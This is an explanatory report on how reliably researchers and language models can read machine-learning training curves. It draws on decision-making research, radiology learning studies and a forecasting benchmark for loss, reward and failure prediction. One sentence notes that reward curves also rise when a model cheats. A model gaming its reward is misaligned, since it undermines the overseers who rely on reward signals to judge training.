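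The model's most important claim, according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Gary Klein's website, is that experience lets people come up with a plausible option first. Later studies tested this in chess, where researchers can grade the moves. Klein reports that the first moves players thought of were much better than chance, and that other researchers replicated the result. This is stronger evidence than the interviews because it measures how good the first options were. But chance is a low bar when many legal moves are bad, and beating it doesn't show that a player's first idea is as good as the move he would find by thinking longer.

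*Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* extends the interview method to crews who operate a US Navy combat system. It covers 183 decisions, 103 of them about what was happening. When the crews had to choose what to do, they came up with 95 percent of their actions by recognition. These figures also come from people's accounts of past incidents, so Doherty's objection applies here. Klein also cites studies that rely less on memory because they observe people working in simulators, including flight crews videotaped while dealing with malfunctions.

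### How a training run differs from a fire

A fire commander takes the first workable action because the fire grows while he thinks. A researcher with a sound checkpoint usually has more time. The researcher in the illustration may not even need to pause the run while she investigates. Pausing 64 GPUs for an hour always wastes 64 GPU-hours, whereas continuing wastes them only if the run is faulty.

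She can also test different remedies from the same starting point, which a fire commander can only imagine doing. She could run training twice from step 82,000, replacing the suspect GPU but keeping the data in one run, and keeping the GPU but skipping the new file in the other. If only the first run avoids the spike, the GPU is the likely cause. Each 500-step test would use about 36 GPU-hours.

Comparing remedies is also more valuable in research than at a fire, because a commander only needs to put the fire out, while researchers often want to know why something failed. Replacing the GPU and skipping the file in the same restart would leave the cause unclear, as Marin's combined changes did.

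Such tests take a lot of compute in the largest runs. One may need the whole cluster and may have to start from a much earlier checkpoint, as when the K2 Team got past a spike only by going back 3,500 steps. If a team can run only one or two tests, an experienced researcher's first guess may be a good place to start.

Klein and colleagues found that people are more likely to compare options when the data are abstract and numerical, when a problem involves many combinations, when groups disagree, or when someone has to justify the choice. All of these can apply to a training run. But people don't always compare options even when they have time. The design engineers in the table were under no time pressure and still handled 60 percent of their difficult decisions by recognition.

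Researchers may also have fewer cases to draw on than fire commanders do. The SmolLM3 engineer who recognized the noisy loss curve was recalling one particular bug. Fire commanders almost never reported thinking of a single earlier case, and Klein and colleagues suspected that less experienced people do this more often. Perhaps researchers who have watched only a few large runs still rely on memories of individual runs because they haven't seen enough to judge reliably what is typical.

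## When experience makes a reader's judgment reliable

Klein's interviews showed how experienced people decide quickly, but not when those decisions can be trusted. He later took up that question with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on errors of intuition. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concludes that experience produces trustworthy intuition only when the environment is regular enough for visible cues to indicate what will happen, and the person has had the chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback.

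### Regularity and feedback

Kahneman and Klein call the link between cues and later outcomes the *validity* of the environment. An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. A poker player can lose with a strong hand, but the odds are stable, so she can learn which hands to bet on. A stock picker gets just as much feedback, but other investors have usually acted on the useful cues already.

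Feedback can be missing even in a regular environment. Kahneman compares anesthesiologists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who may never hear about the abnormalities they missed.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if its feedback is prompt and accurate, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known example of a wicked environment involves a physician who was famous for predicting typhoid. The physician felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he infected many of the patients he picked out, and he became more confident each time one of them fell ill.

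Researchers can learn false lessons from training runs in a similar way. Suppose nine in ten loss spikes recover on their own, and a researcher lowers the learning rate after every spike. Even if this does nothing, it will seem to work nine times out of ten. If she also stops every run that looks bad, she will find out when a run she trusted goes wrong, but never when a run she stopped would have done well. A team could correct for this by picking a few of the bad-looking runs at random and letting them finish.

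### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped assess candidates for officer training by watching groups of them solve a problem without an appointed leader. He and his colleagues felt sure they could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that their predictions were little better than guesses, yet they felt just as sure about the next group.

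Confidence mostly reflects how easily a judgment comes to mind and how well the evidence fits together. But a single bug can make the evidence fit together. If a model can see the answers, the training loss, the validation loss and the smoothed curve can all look excellent. A reader who sees all three plots will feel surer than one who sees only one, although the same bug produced them all.

Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by how predictable the environment is and how much feedback the person has had in it, and giving little weight to how sure the person feels. For training runs, that means checking how well the early part of a run predicts the rest.

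### How predictable a loss curve is

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* provides the best available evidence. Its benchmark contains 682 public runs: 150 of pretraining, 150 of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples), 150 of reinforcement learning, and 232 that 184 authors had shared on Hugging Face. A forecaster sees the first 20 percent of a run and predicts the curve at eight later points, from 30 percent to the end. The researchers tested 11 language models against eight other forecasting methods. The language models could also see the run's settings, a description and parts of the code.

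They scored each forecast against the simplest possible one, which repeats the last value seen:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of repeating the last value)

If a forecast is off by 0.07 on average and repeating the last value is off by 0.20, the error ratio is 0.35 and the skill is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than repeating the last value scores below zero. To combine runs, the researchers took the geometric mean of the error ratios, so halving the error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out.

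One of the runs trained a tiny model for 1,058 steps, and its loss fell from 11.21 to 6.79 over the first fifth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predicted a final loss of 4.98, and the run ended at 5.14. The model's average error over the eight points was 0.045, against 1.24 for repeating the last value, which gives a skill of 0.96. When it saw only the curve, its average error was 0.58.

Most forecasts were less accurate than that. The table gives the scores of the strongest language models with full context and of LC-PFN, a small neural network that extrapolates curves without any information about the experiment.

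| Runs | Language model | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.70 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning loss | 0.65 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.55 |
| Both kinds of loss together | 0.66 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.43 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.13 |
| Runs shared on Hugging Face | 0.31 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.07 |

On loss curves, the best methods had about a third of the error of repeating the last value. The difference between 0.66 and 0.62 is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 5 did better on loss curves overall when it saw only the curve, with a score of 0.71, so most of the useful information is in the curve's shape. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got most of their skill from the first tenth of a run.

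The main comparison includes no human forecasters, so it measures how regular the runs are, and only indirectly what researchers could learn to see in them. If a program can forecast a run from its log, the log must contain the cues, even if no one has learned to read them. There may also be cues that the log doesn't record, so a run that no program can forecast may still have them.

Loss curves are even more regular than these scores suggest. The researchers trained 72 small models, and the final losses of runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 0.006. The settings therefore almost completely determine the final loss of such a run. The forecasters were far less precise. On Marin's pretraining runs, Claude Opus 5 was off by 0.15 on average. A reader who is no more accurate than that can tell from the early curve roughly where the loss is heading, but not whether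 it will end at 2.40 or 2.42.

Seeing the complete curves of three past runs with similar settings cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39 percent, while seeing three random past runs made almost no difference. Giving the models tools to run code and search the literature also helped little. However, similar runs more than doubled the error on 11 to 16 percent of the questions.

A researcher comparing many runs may only need to know which will end best. The benchmark includes *sweeps*, sets of runs that differ in a few chosen settings, and a simple policy is to continue the runs that lead at the 20 percent mark. On the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sweeps, the language models' forecasts did no better than this policy. When GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run from each of ten pretraining sweeps, the gap between its pick and the best result averaged at most 1 percent of the sweep's range.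 The simple policy had to continue a quarter to a half of the runs to do as well.

An early lead is a poor predictor of the final result when something important happens later in training. In half of the researchers' own 72 runs, a code change froze part of the model at step 150, after the 20 percent mark. Across 36 pairs of runs, the run that was ahead at that mark ended with the lower loss 46 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had read a description of the change, chose correctly every time. Even an experienced reader could not have predicted the freeze from the curves alone.

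### Rewards and sparse logs

Rewards are much harder to forecast than losses. In many runs, the reward fluctuates so much that the last value is a good guess. On these runs, LC-PFN scored only 0.13. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43, but only 0.33 when given only the curve, so knowing the task and the method matters more here than for losses.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted fine-tuning losses as well as GPT-5.6 Sol but scored −0.15 on rewards, mainly because it kept predicting further gains. About half of its reward forecasts went outside the range that the run ever reached. A researcher who hopes that her experiment will work could easily make the same error.

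More experience of the wrong kind didn't improve a model's reward forecasts. The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter language model to forecast training runs from their settings and early curves. When they increased its training set from 918 runs to 8,727, its loss forecasts improved slightly, but its skill at forecasting rewards fell from −0.08 to −0.64. Nearly all of the added runs were pretraining runs. A smaller model, trained later and for longer on a set with many more reinforcement-learning runs, reached 0.22 on rewards in a separate test.

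The runs shared on Hugging Face were hard to forecast largely because they were logged so sparsely. Each 2 percent of a run typically contained 7 measurements, compared with 59 in the runs from large projects. The researchers removed points from the well-logged curves and added noise to match the Hugging Face runs. They then fitted the best smooth curve to each run in hindsight and found that sparser, noisier logging accounted for 95 percent of the difference in fit between the two groups. A reader's experience can't make up for missing measurements. Most of the other curated runs come from large projects with good logs, so the benchmark probably makes training look more predictable than it usually is.

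### Warnings of failure

A forecaster that can predict a healthy loss curve may still be unable to tell which runs will fail. The researchers matched 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. They counted a run as failed if its loss jumped and didn't recover, its reward collapsed, its KL divergence rose sharply, or its values became infinite or NaN.

The *AUROC* measures how well a monitor warns of failure, as the chance that it ranks a failing run as riskier than a healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.73 when the data ended 2 percent of the run's length before the failure. When the data ended 10 percent before, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67.

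A real monitor also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. In a second test, each monitor checked every run at up to four points and could raise one alarm, with a threshold set to allow about one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best general monitor, a set of decision trees that used statistics from the curves, caught 41 percent of the failures (interval 32 to 51 percent). The best language model caught 36 percent, and a rule based on the gradient norm caught 30 percent. A rule based on loss spikes caught 17 percent, about the same as random alarms would have. A threshold on the KL divergence caught 51 percent, but the researchers had used KL divergence to label 38 of the failures.

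Even the best of these monitors would be wrong most of the time in ordinary use. Suppose that 5 percent of runs fail. Out of 2,000 runs, 100 will fail, and the monitor will catch 41 of them. It will also raise false alarms on a fifth of the 1,900 healthy runs, which is 380. The share of alarms that are right is

41 / (41 + 380) = 0.097

or about one in ten. In the study, where a third of the runs failed, about half of the alarms were right. To do as well when only 5 percent fail, the monitor would have to catch just as many failures with false alarms on about 2 percent of healthy runs.

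Stopping a run at every alarm would waste far more training than it saved. In the test, stopping at the decision trees' alarms would have saved an average of 20 percent of the planned training for each failed run, counting missed failures as zero, and discarded an average of 17 percent for each healthy run. Across 2,000 runs of equal size, that would save the equivalent of 20 full runs and throw away about 320. An alarm like this can justify an extra checkpoint or a closer look, but not stopping the run.

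The decision trees had a d′ of about 0.6, compared with about 1 for radiologists who glimpsed a mammogram. The tasks aren't equivalent, because the radiologists had to detect an abnormality that was already there, while the trees had to predict something that hadn't happened yet.

The language models' reasons for their alarms also suggest which warnings to take seriously. The researchers classified the reasons for 90 alarms. The models cited the run's settings in 77 percent of false alarms and 50 percent of correct early ones. They cited the shape of the curve and the gradient norm more often in the correct alarms. When GPT-5.6 Sol and the related GPT-5.6 Luna were given only the settings or the first 10 percent of a run, they did little better than chance.

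*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* concludes that the usual logged numbers give little warning and suggests looking at data, outputs, gradients and checkpoints. Huang and colleagues found an earlier signal in the weights, and Bergsma and colleagues found one by comparing a run with a smaller model's curve. Both cases involved particular faults, so neither method is a general way to detect faults.

### Experts who judge from descriptions

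Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, and there are tests of that judgment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 natural language processing researchers which of two ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The test had 45 pairs of ideas from published papers, on five topics. Five researchers with a background in the topic judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on each judgment.

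The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent. With so few pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 34 to 63 percent, so the researchers may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect. The best researcher on each topic did better, with 60 percent overall, but Wen and colleagues chose those researchers using the results of the same test.

Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared view, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69 percent of the time.

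The descriptions seem to contain useful cues. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it access to related papers, and it got 29 of the 45 right. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77 percent of the time, while the same model without that training was close to chance. Researchers may do badly partly because they rarely get this kind of feedback. Few people compare thousands of ideas with their results, and the ideas that researchers reject usually go untested.

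*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports a similar failure among people who run A/B tests. In these tests, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and counts which version leads more of them to buy or sign up. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience, tried to pick the winners of 50 past tests from screenshots. They were right 48.5 percent of the time, and high confidence barely changed that, with 49.3 percent correct.

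Their agreement was much stronger than their accuracy. Dooskin measured it with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The average for pairs of practitioners was 0.53. When judgments overlap this much, adding people adds little information. If ρ is the correlation between the judgments of n people, they are worth about

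n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgments. With 15 people and a correlation of 0.54, that comes to 1.8. The majority of the 15 was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

The company that ran this study sells a product that addresses the problem it studied, and it labels the result exploratory. But Dooskin also cites a survey in which more than 200 practitioners averaged 2.3 correct answers out of 8, again about chance. People who run A/B tests find out which version won, so lack of feedback is a less likely explanation here than it is for research ideas. More likely, visitors' behavior is hard to predict from how a page looks.

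The same thing could happen with training curves. If ten researchers learned the same rules of thumb from the same blog posts, their agreement that a run will fail is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached that judgment independently.

A researcher who is a poor judge of which ideas to try may still be a good judge of runs in progress, so these experiments don't show that researchers read curves badly. An idea's description is written before anyone knows whether something will go wrong in carrying it out, while a curve is a partial measurement of the outcome. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of losses from the settings alone had 1.32 times the error of repeating the value at the 20 percent mark. Once it was given the first 20 percent of the curve, the ratio fell to 0.39. The settings were still somewhat useful, since in a related test its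 predictions from them put runs in roughly the right order.

### Which judgments to trust

Pretraining loss comes closest to meeting both conditions. It is regular, and a reader who predicts the loss a thousand steps ahead soon finds out whether she was right. An experienced researcher's quick impression that a familiar kind of run is on course therefore deserves some trust. Her impression deserves less trust when the design is new or the model is much larger than any she has watched, as Marin's larger run showed. She needs a reference run to judge small differences in the level of the loss.

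Rewards are less regular, and they can mislead a reader because they also rise when a model cheats. She can learn from rewards only if she also reads transcripts, and what she learns on one task may not apply to the next. Her first impression of a reward curve is best treated as a reason to wait for more data.

Recognizing that a run has failed is much easier than predicting that it will. Ordinary logs contain only weak signs of a coming failure, and failures are rare enough that most alarms will be false. Readers who stop suspicious runs also can't learn from their false alarms, because they never see whether the run would have recovered. A strong feeling that a healthy-looking run is about to fail deserves little weight unless the reader can point to a measurement that supports it.

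The benchmark doesn't cover evaluation scores, so the argument about them is based on how evaluations work. Someone who suspects that the grading program is rejecting correct answers can open ten transcripts and find out within minutes, which makes this a kind environment for learning to spot such faults. But when a team picks the model that leads by two points and drops the other, it usually never learns whether the lead was real, so years of reading score tables may teach people very little about which small leads to believe.

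## How much exposure the skill needs, and of what kind

Good feedback only helps a reader who sees enough cases to learn from it. Estimates of how many cases people need range from about 50 medical scans to tens of thousands of chess patterns, partly because they measure different things. None of these estimates comes from machine learning.

### What the counts measure

In the 1970s Simon and Gilmartin wrote a program that stored familiar groups of chess pieces, called chunks, and used them to rebuild positions from memory. They extrapolated from its performance to estimate that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Gobet and Simon later used up to 300,000 in a program that imitated masters' recall. These figures can't sensibly be converted into a number of loss curves. They depend on what each program treats as a chunk, and they describe what a master has in memory, not how many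 games he had to see. The two differ because one game contains dozens of positions and many chunks recur in thousands of games.

Medical studies usually measure exposure by the number of images read. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Early stage of radiological expertise modulates resting-state local coherence*, tested 22 interns who had trained for a month in a hospital's X-ray department. The interns read 25 to 35 cases a day, wrote a report on each, and got written feedback from a tutor. Each intern had read at least 600 cases, and the average was 767. On an X-ray reading test, their AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.53 for people of the same age and education with no X-ray experience. The interns also answered about a second faster.

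The 767 cases were just the number that fitted into the month. The researchers compared the interns with other people, not with their own earlier performance, so the interns might have scored as well after 300 cases. The interns were also medical students, so some of their advantage may have come from knowing anatomy.

To find out how quickly people learn, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly and plot their performance against the number of cases. Pusic and colleagues did this with trainees who judged 234 ankle X-rays and got feedback after each one. The researchers could then see where the gains from practice began to shrink.

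*Prostate MRI learning curves* followed trainees through 200 prostate scans. Radiology trainees cut their reading time by 101 seconds per scan over the first 50 cases and by 174 seconds over all 200. Urology trainees cut theirs by 168 and 216 seconds. Both groups gained most of their speed in the first 50 cases, although trainees can get faster without getting more accurate.

*Inter-reader agreement in multimodality imaging of carotid plaque-RADS* measured how closely readers agreed with an expert when scoring deposits in the neck arteries of 250 patients. It used kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A beginner using ultrasound had a kappa of 0.29 for the first 50 patients and 0.50 by the 200th, then barely improved. Most of the other readers levelled off after 100 to 150 patients. Levelling off only means that more of the same practice had stopped helping,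 since the beginner still had a lot to learn at 0.50.

These studies suggest that people make much of their early progress on a narrow visual task within 50 to 200 cases. Reading a training run involves many narrow tasks, such as judging whether the loss has recovered from a spike or whether a reward curve has really stopped rising. Researchers would probably need that many examples for each.

### Volume and accuracy in mammography

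Mammography has the best data on long-term exposure. Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues (2017), in *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, interviewed 17 radiologists, one of whom said that becoming an expert takes at least 2,000 mammograms a year. That is one radiologist's belief, and it may just repeat the rules, since Australia requires 2,000 reads a year. Its screening programme also makes new readers do 2,000 practice reads, which a senior radiologist reviews, before they work alone.

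Other countries have chosen very different minimums. Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances*, give 960 every two years for the United States and 5,000 a year for European countries. They also tested 905 readers on sets of 60 cases, 20 of which showed cancer:

| Mammograms read per week | Readers | Average AUROC |
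|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.70 |
| Fewer than 20 | 261 | 0.78 |
| 20–50 | 72 | 0.84 |
| 51–100 | 113 | 0.85 |
| 101–150 | 122 | 0.86 |
| 151–200 | 167 | 0.85 |
| More than 200 | 157 | 0.87 |

Most of the difference lies below 20 to 50 a week, or about 1,000 to 2,600 a year, so the radiologist's 2,000 is at least plausible. However, the study compared different people at one time, and good readers may choose or receive more of this work. Volume was also a limited guide to who read well. A model using only a reader's weekly volume and the difficulty of the test distinguished the top quarter of readers from the bottom quarter with an AUROC of 0.75. Adding factors such as years of experience and hours of reading raised the figure to 0.89.

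Gandomkar and colleagues list earlier studies in which accuracy rose with reading volume, fell with it, peaked at a middle volume, or was unrelated to it. These findings may conflict partly because volume affects false alarms more than missed cancers. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The seven who didn't routinely read mammograms caught 84 percent of the cancers, compared with 85 percent for the routine readers. But the seven correctly cleared only 56 percent of the healthy women, compared with 66 percent for the routine readers.

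A study of ten years of Norwegian screening found a similar pattern. RSNA's *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography* reports that the best range may be 4,000 to 10,000 mammograms a year. In an editorial on the study, Rosenberg notes that false-positive rates are high for a radiologist's first 20,000 mammograms, while cancer detection depends less on experience. Reading that many would take ten years at 2,000 a year.

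If reading training runs is similar, long experience would mainly teach researchers which strange-looking curves are harmless. That would be useful because most loss spikes recover. It would also mean that beginners need to see many healthy runs, not only failed ones. One of the Australian radiologists complained that academic training doesn't normally teach people to read normal cases.

Most of the radiologists in those interviews thought that someone could read many images without improving if they got no feedback. Readers in the screening programme receive monthly biopsy results and a quarterly report on the cancers they found and missed. In *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance* (2014), Buist, Anderson and colleagues found that radiologists who did more follow-up examinations on women they had recalled themselves detected more cancers. These radiologists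 also had more false alarms, so they may have detected more cancers partly because they were more willing to recall people.

Some published counts concern how many cases it takes to measure skill rather than acquire it. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a radiologist must read 2,770 screening mammograms a year before anyone can be 95 percent confident that the radiologist's performance is adequate. So many are needed because cancer is rare in screening, and even a busy radiologist has few chances to find or miss one. A laboratory would have the same difficulty finding out which of its researchers are good at catching rare faults.

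### Deliberate practice

Counting cases ignores differences in the kind of experience. In 1993 Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer argued that the experience that matters is *deliberate practice*, in which people work on tasks designed to improve a particular weakness, get feedback and try again. They asked violin students at a Berlin academy how much they had practised alone. By age 18 the best students had averaged about 7,400 hours, the good ones 5,300, and those training to be music teachers 3,400. Ericsson and his colleagues claimed that such differences largely explain differences in performance, even among the elite.

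Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald tested that claim in 2014 by pooling 88 studies. Deliberate practice accounted for 26 percent of the variation in performance in games, 21 percent in music, 18 percent in sports, 4 percent in education and less than 1 percent in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of the studies counted activities that lacked a teacher or individual feedback, which didn't meet his definition of deliberate practice. His objection is reasonable, but a strict definition also leaves much less evidence for his own claim.

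Practice can be useful even when it explains only a low percentage of the variation in performance. If every doctor in a study has trained for about ten years, differences in practice can't explain much of the variation among them, even if they learned nearly everything they know by practising. In the meta-analysis, practice also explained more of the variation in predictable activities (24 percent) than in unpredictable ones (4 percent). This fits Kahneman and Klein's argument about regular environments, and it suggests that practice would help more with reading loss curves than with reading rewards.

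Deliberate practice requires a supply of suitable cases. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* points out that teachers can build one for X-rays by collecting hundreds of images from patients whose diagnoses doctors have verified. Without such a collection, students learn from whatever cases they happen to see. Waechter, Reading and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation*, say this is probably how most medical students learn to read heart recordings. Machine-learning researchers learn in much the same way, since they mostly see the faults that occur in their own projects.

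### Repetition, variety and contrast

A course for German dental students shows the effect of high-volume practice with almost no feedback. Each student diagnosed 100 dental X-rays within a week, working in a team of three, and wrote a report on each. Nobody corrected the reports, though a radiologist later discussed two of the X-rays with each student. This is *massed practice*, in which people do a lot of one task in a short time. Richter, Scheiter and colleagues tested 55 of the students before and after the course on ten X-rays of the whole jaw, which contained 95 abnormalities in total (*How massed practice improves visual expertise in reading panoramic radiographs*, 2020).

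The students found 35 percent of the abnormalities around the teeth before training and 51 percent after it. Towards the edges of the image, where abnormalities are rarer, the share rose from 12 to 48 percent. But while each student found about six more real abnormalities near the edges on average, they also marked about five more healthy spots as abnormal, so the share of correct marks there fell from 67 to 57 percent. Eye tracking showed that they were looking at more of each image. They seem to have learned where to look faster than they learned what was abnormal.

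The study had no control group, the students also attended radiology lectures that semester, and both tests used the same ten X-rays, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the students' gains on a written test of dental pathology were unrelated to how accurately they read the X-rays. Richter and colleagues also report that accuracy stays at about 50 percent for the rest of training, even though the students go on to treat patients and read X-rays with experienced dentists.

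With immediate feedback, people can improve on much harder images. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, trained 60 people with no medical background over four days. Each trial showed two chest X-rays side by side, only one of which had a tumour. The learner chose the one with the tumour, saw the right answer, clicked where the tumour seemed to be, and then saw its actual position.

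Everyone did 180 trials a day. One group saw 30 pairs six times each day, and the other saw 60 pairs three times. The researchers tested both groups by showing single X-rays and asking whether each patient had cancer. Before training, d′ was about zero. Afterwards, it was about 0.8 on new X-rays in both groups. On X-rays from the training set, it was about 1.3 for the 30-pair group and 0.8 for the 60-pair group. The extra repetition helped people with the images they had trained on but not with new ones.

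The researchers also tested images with the tumour cut out. People could still classify the ones they had trained on, but not new ones, so they must have memorized irrelevant details, such as a slightly darker rib cage. A researcher who studies a few famous loss curves could similarly learn to recognize those particular plots rather than the faults they show. Practice should therefore include a test on runs the learner hasn't seen.

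People did poorly when Sha and colleagues showed them only the tumour. They did better with a slightly larger piece that included some surrounding tissue, probably because they needed to see the contrast between the two. The side-by-side training also let them contrast healthy and diseased lungs, but every group trained that way, so we can't tell from the study how much this helped. The training didn't teach people to see the faintest tumours, which they flagged 41 percent of the time, the same rate as for healthy X-rays.

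Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, got a similar result for repetition. Novices who saw 320 hip X-rays twice did as well on new images as novices who saw 640 different ones. A group that saw 62 difficult X-rays four times did worse than a group that saw 200 ordinary ones once, although the researchers had expected people to learn faster from difficult images. They think this was mainly because the difficult set didn't resemble the test, though having fewer different images may also have contributed. A course that showed researchers only the most puzzling training runs could fail for the same reason.

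### Rare faults and the prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later found this *prevalence effect* in radiologists, who missed 12 percent of a set of breast cancers when half the cases showed cancer and 30 percent when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work.

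Much of the effect comes from people becoming more reluctant to say that a target is there, not necessarily from becoming worse at seeing it. Suppose a researcher flags 84 percent of faulty runs and 16 percent of healthy ones, which gives a d′ of about 2. If she becomes more reluctant, she might flag 70 percent of faulty runs and 7 percent of healthy ones. Her d′ would still be about 2, but she would miss nearly twice as many faulty runs.

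This reluctance can be sensible. If 20 runs in 1,000 are faulty, the change raises her missed faults from about 3 to 6 and cuts her false alarms from about 157 to 69. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does, and it is a poor one when recent checkpoints mean that a false alarm loses little work.

Fleck and Mitroff argued that some of these misses were slips, because people had got used to pressing the key for "nothing there". When they let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. However, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that many misses remained in a more realistic baggage task, even when people could correct themselves.

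Wolfe and colleagues also found that after short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback, people missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. A practice set can therefore contain far more faults than real work does, but the learner should know this, or she may raise too many alarms.

It also gives people more experience with rare cases. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has breast cancer, so 2,000 ordinary mammograms contain fewer than 20 cancers. One of the 60-case sets used by Gandomkar and colleagues contains 20 cancers.

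### An estimate for researchers

The following estimate is arithmetic, not a research finding. Suppose a certain fault affects 2 percent of training runs, and a researcher needs to meet it 50 times before she can recognize it at a glance. She will need about

50 / 0.02 = 2,500 runs

At ten runs a day for 220 working days, she sees 2,200 runs a year, so this would take her nearly 14 months. If the fault affects 0.2 percent of runs, it would take more than 11 years.

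The requirement of 50 is a guess, and the rest of the calculation is optimistic. Because faults don't arrive at regular intervals, she would need about 3,100 runs to be 95 percent sure of encountering this one 50 times. If she misses 30 percent of the cases, as Wolfe's volunteers did with rare targets, she would need 50 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about 3,600 runs, to notice it 50 times on average. She would also have to learn what had gone wrong each time. And she would have to look at all these runs herself, which is less likely once agents do the monitoring.

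Ten runs a day is realistic for someone who trains tiny models for a few minutes at a time. The person in charge of a laboratory's largest pretraining runs might see four a year. In ten years that makes 40 runs, and the chance of meeting the fault even once is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.55

Counting runs understates what this person sees, because a large run lasts for weeks and contains many events. Someone could become very familiar with loss spikes by studying the 977 spike episodes in the K2-Horizon histories. But spikes from one run share a model design, a dataset and most settings, so each additional one teaches less than a spike from a different run would. As a rough estimate from the formula for overlapping judgments, 100 spikes from the same run would provide about as much information as two independent ones if the correlation between them were 0.5.

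Someone who watches many small runs sees more variety but may never see the problems that appear only at scale. Marin's recipe was stable at 8 billion weights but produced spikes at 32 billion. A researcher who had watched thousands of small runs with that recipe could have become confident that it was safe.

### Ways to practise

Some kinds of practice could provide useful cases much faster. The experiments described below tested human learners in other fields, so how well these methods would work for training diagnostics is a matter of judgment.

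Kellman developed *perceptual learning modules*, in which people classify many short examples and get immediate feedback. The examples keep changing so that learners can't just memorize them. In 1994 Kellman and Kaiser tried this with flight instruments. After one or two hours, people who had never flown could tell from the instruments what an aircraft was doing as accurately as experienced pilots who hadn't used the module, and faster, although they hadn't learned to fly. An instrument panel is a fairly close match for a training dashboard because the reader has to combine several readings.

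Chen and colleagues describe a module by Krasne and colleagues in which medical students classified 261 images of skin tissue as normal or diseased. They spent a median of 15 minutes on it, and their accuracy rose by about 13 percent.

In their own hip-fracture study, Chen and colleagues estimated that the five best novices would match certified radiologists after 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes. They picked those five using half of the final test and scored them on the other half, which reduces the role of luck. But even after as many as 1,280 images, the average novice did not reach the level of radiologists in their first two years of training, and the researchers had excluded nine people who never did better than chance. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* cites studies like these as evidence that people can learn to locate an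 abnormality without years of medical experience, though locating one kind of abnormality in a cropped image is a much smaller task than diagnosing a patient.

In a module for training runs, learners could look at a loss curve and a gradient norm, decide what is wrong, if anything, and then see the answer. Google's four exercises on loss curves have this format. They cover a curve that oscillates, one that jumps, one that gets stuck, and a test loss that drifts away from the training loss, with explanations of why each answer is right or wrong. They are useful for teaching rules, but one example of each problem gives learners very little perceptual practice. They never have to distinguish a curve that oscillates because of a fault from a healthy but noisy one.

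A team could produce the missing examples by planting faults in small runs. Ten faults with 50 examples each, plus 500 healthy runs, would make 1,000 runs. At ten minutes each on one GPU, they would take about 167 GPU-hours and cost about $500 at the earlier rate of $3 per GPU-hour. The team would know the right answer for every run and could show each faulty run beside a healthy one with the same random seed. It should vary the data, model size and settings so that learners don't just memorize the look of one experiment.

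Some faults wouldn't show up within ten minutes. The precision error that Huang and colleagues planted didn't raise the loss until about step 19,000. Neither they nor Ben Braiek and Khomh, who also planted faults, measured whether people learn from such examples. Airports already use planted targets with human screeners. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they caught them.

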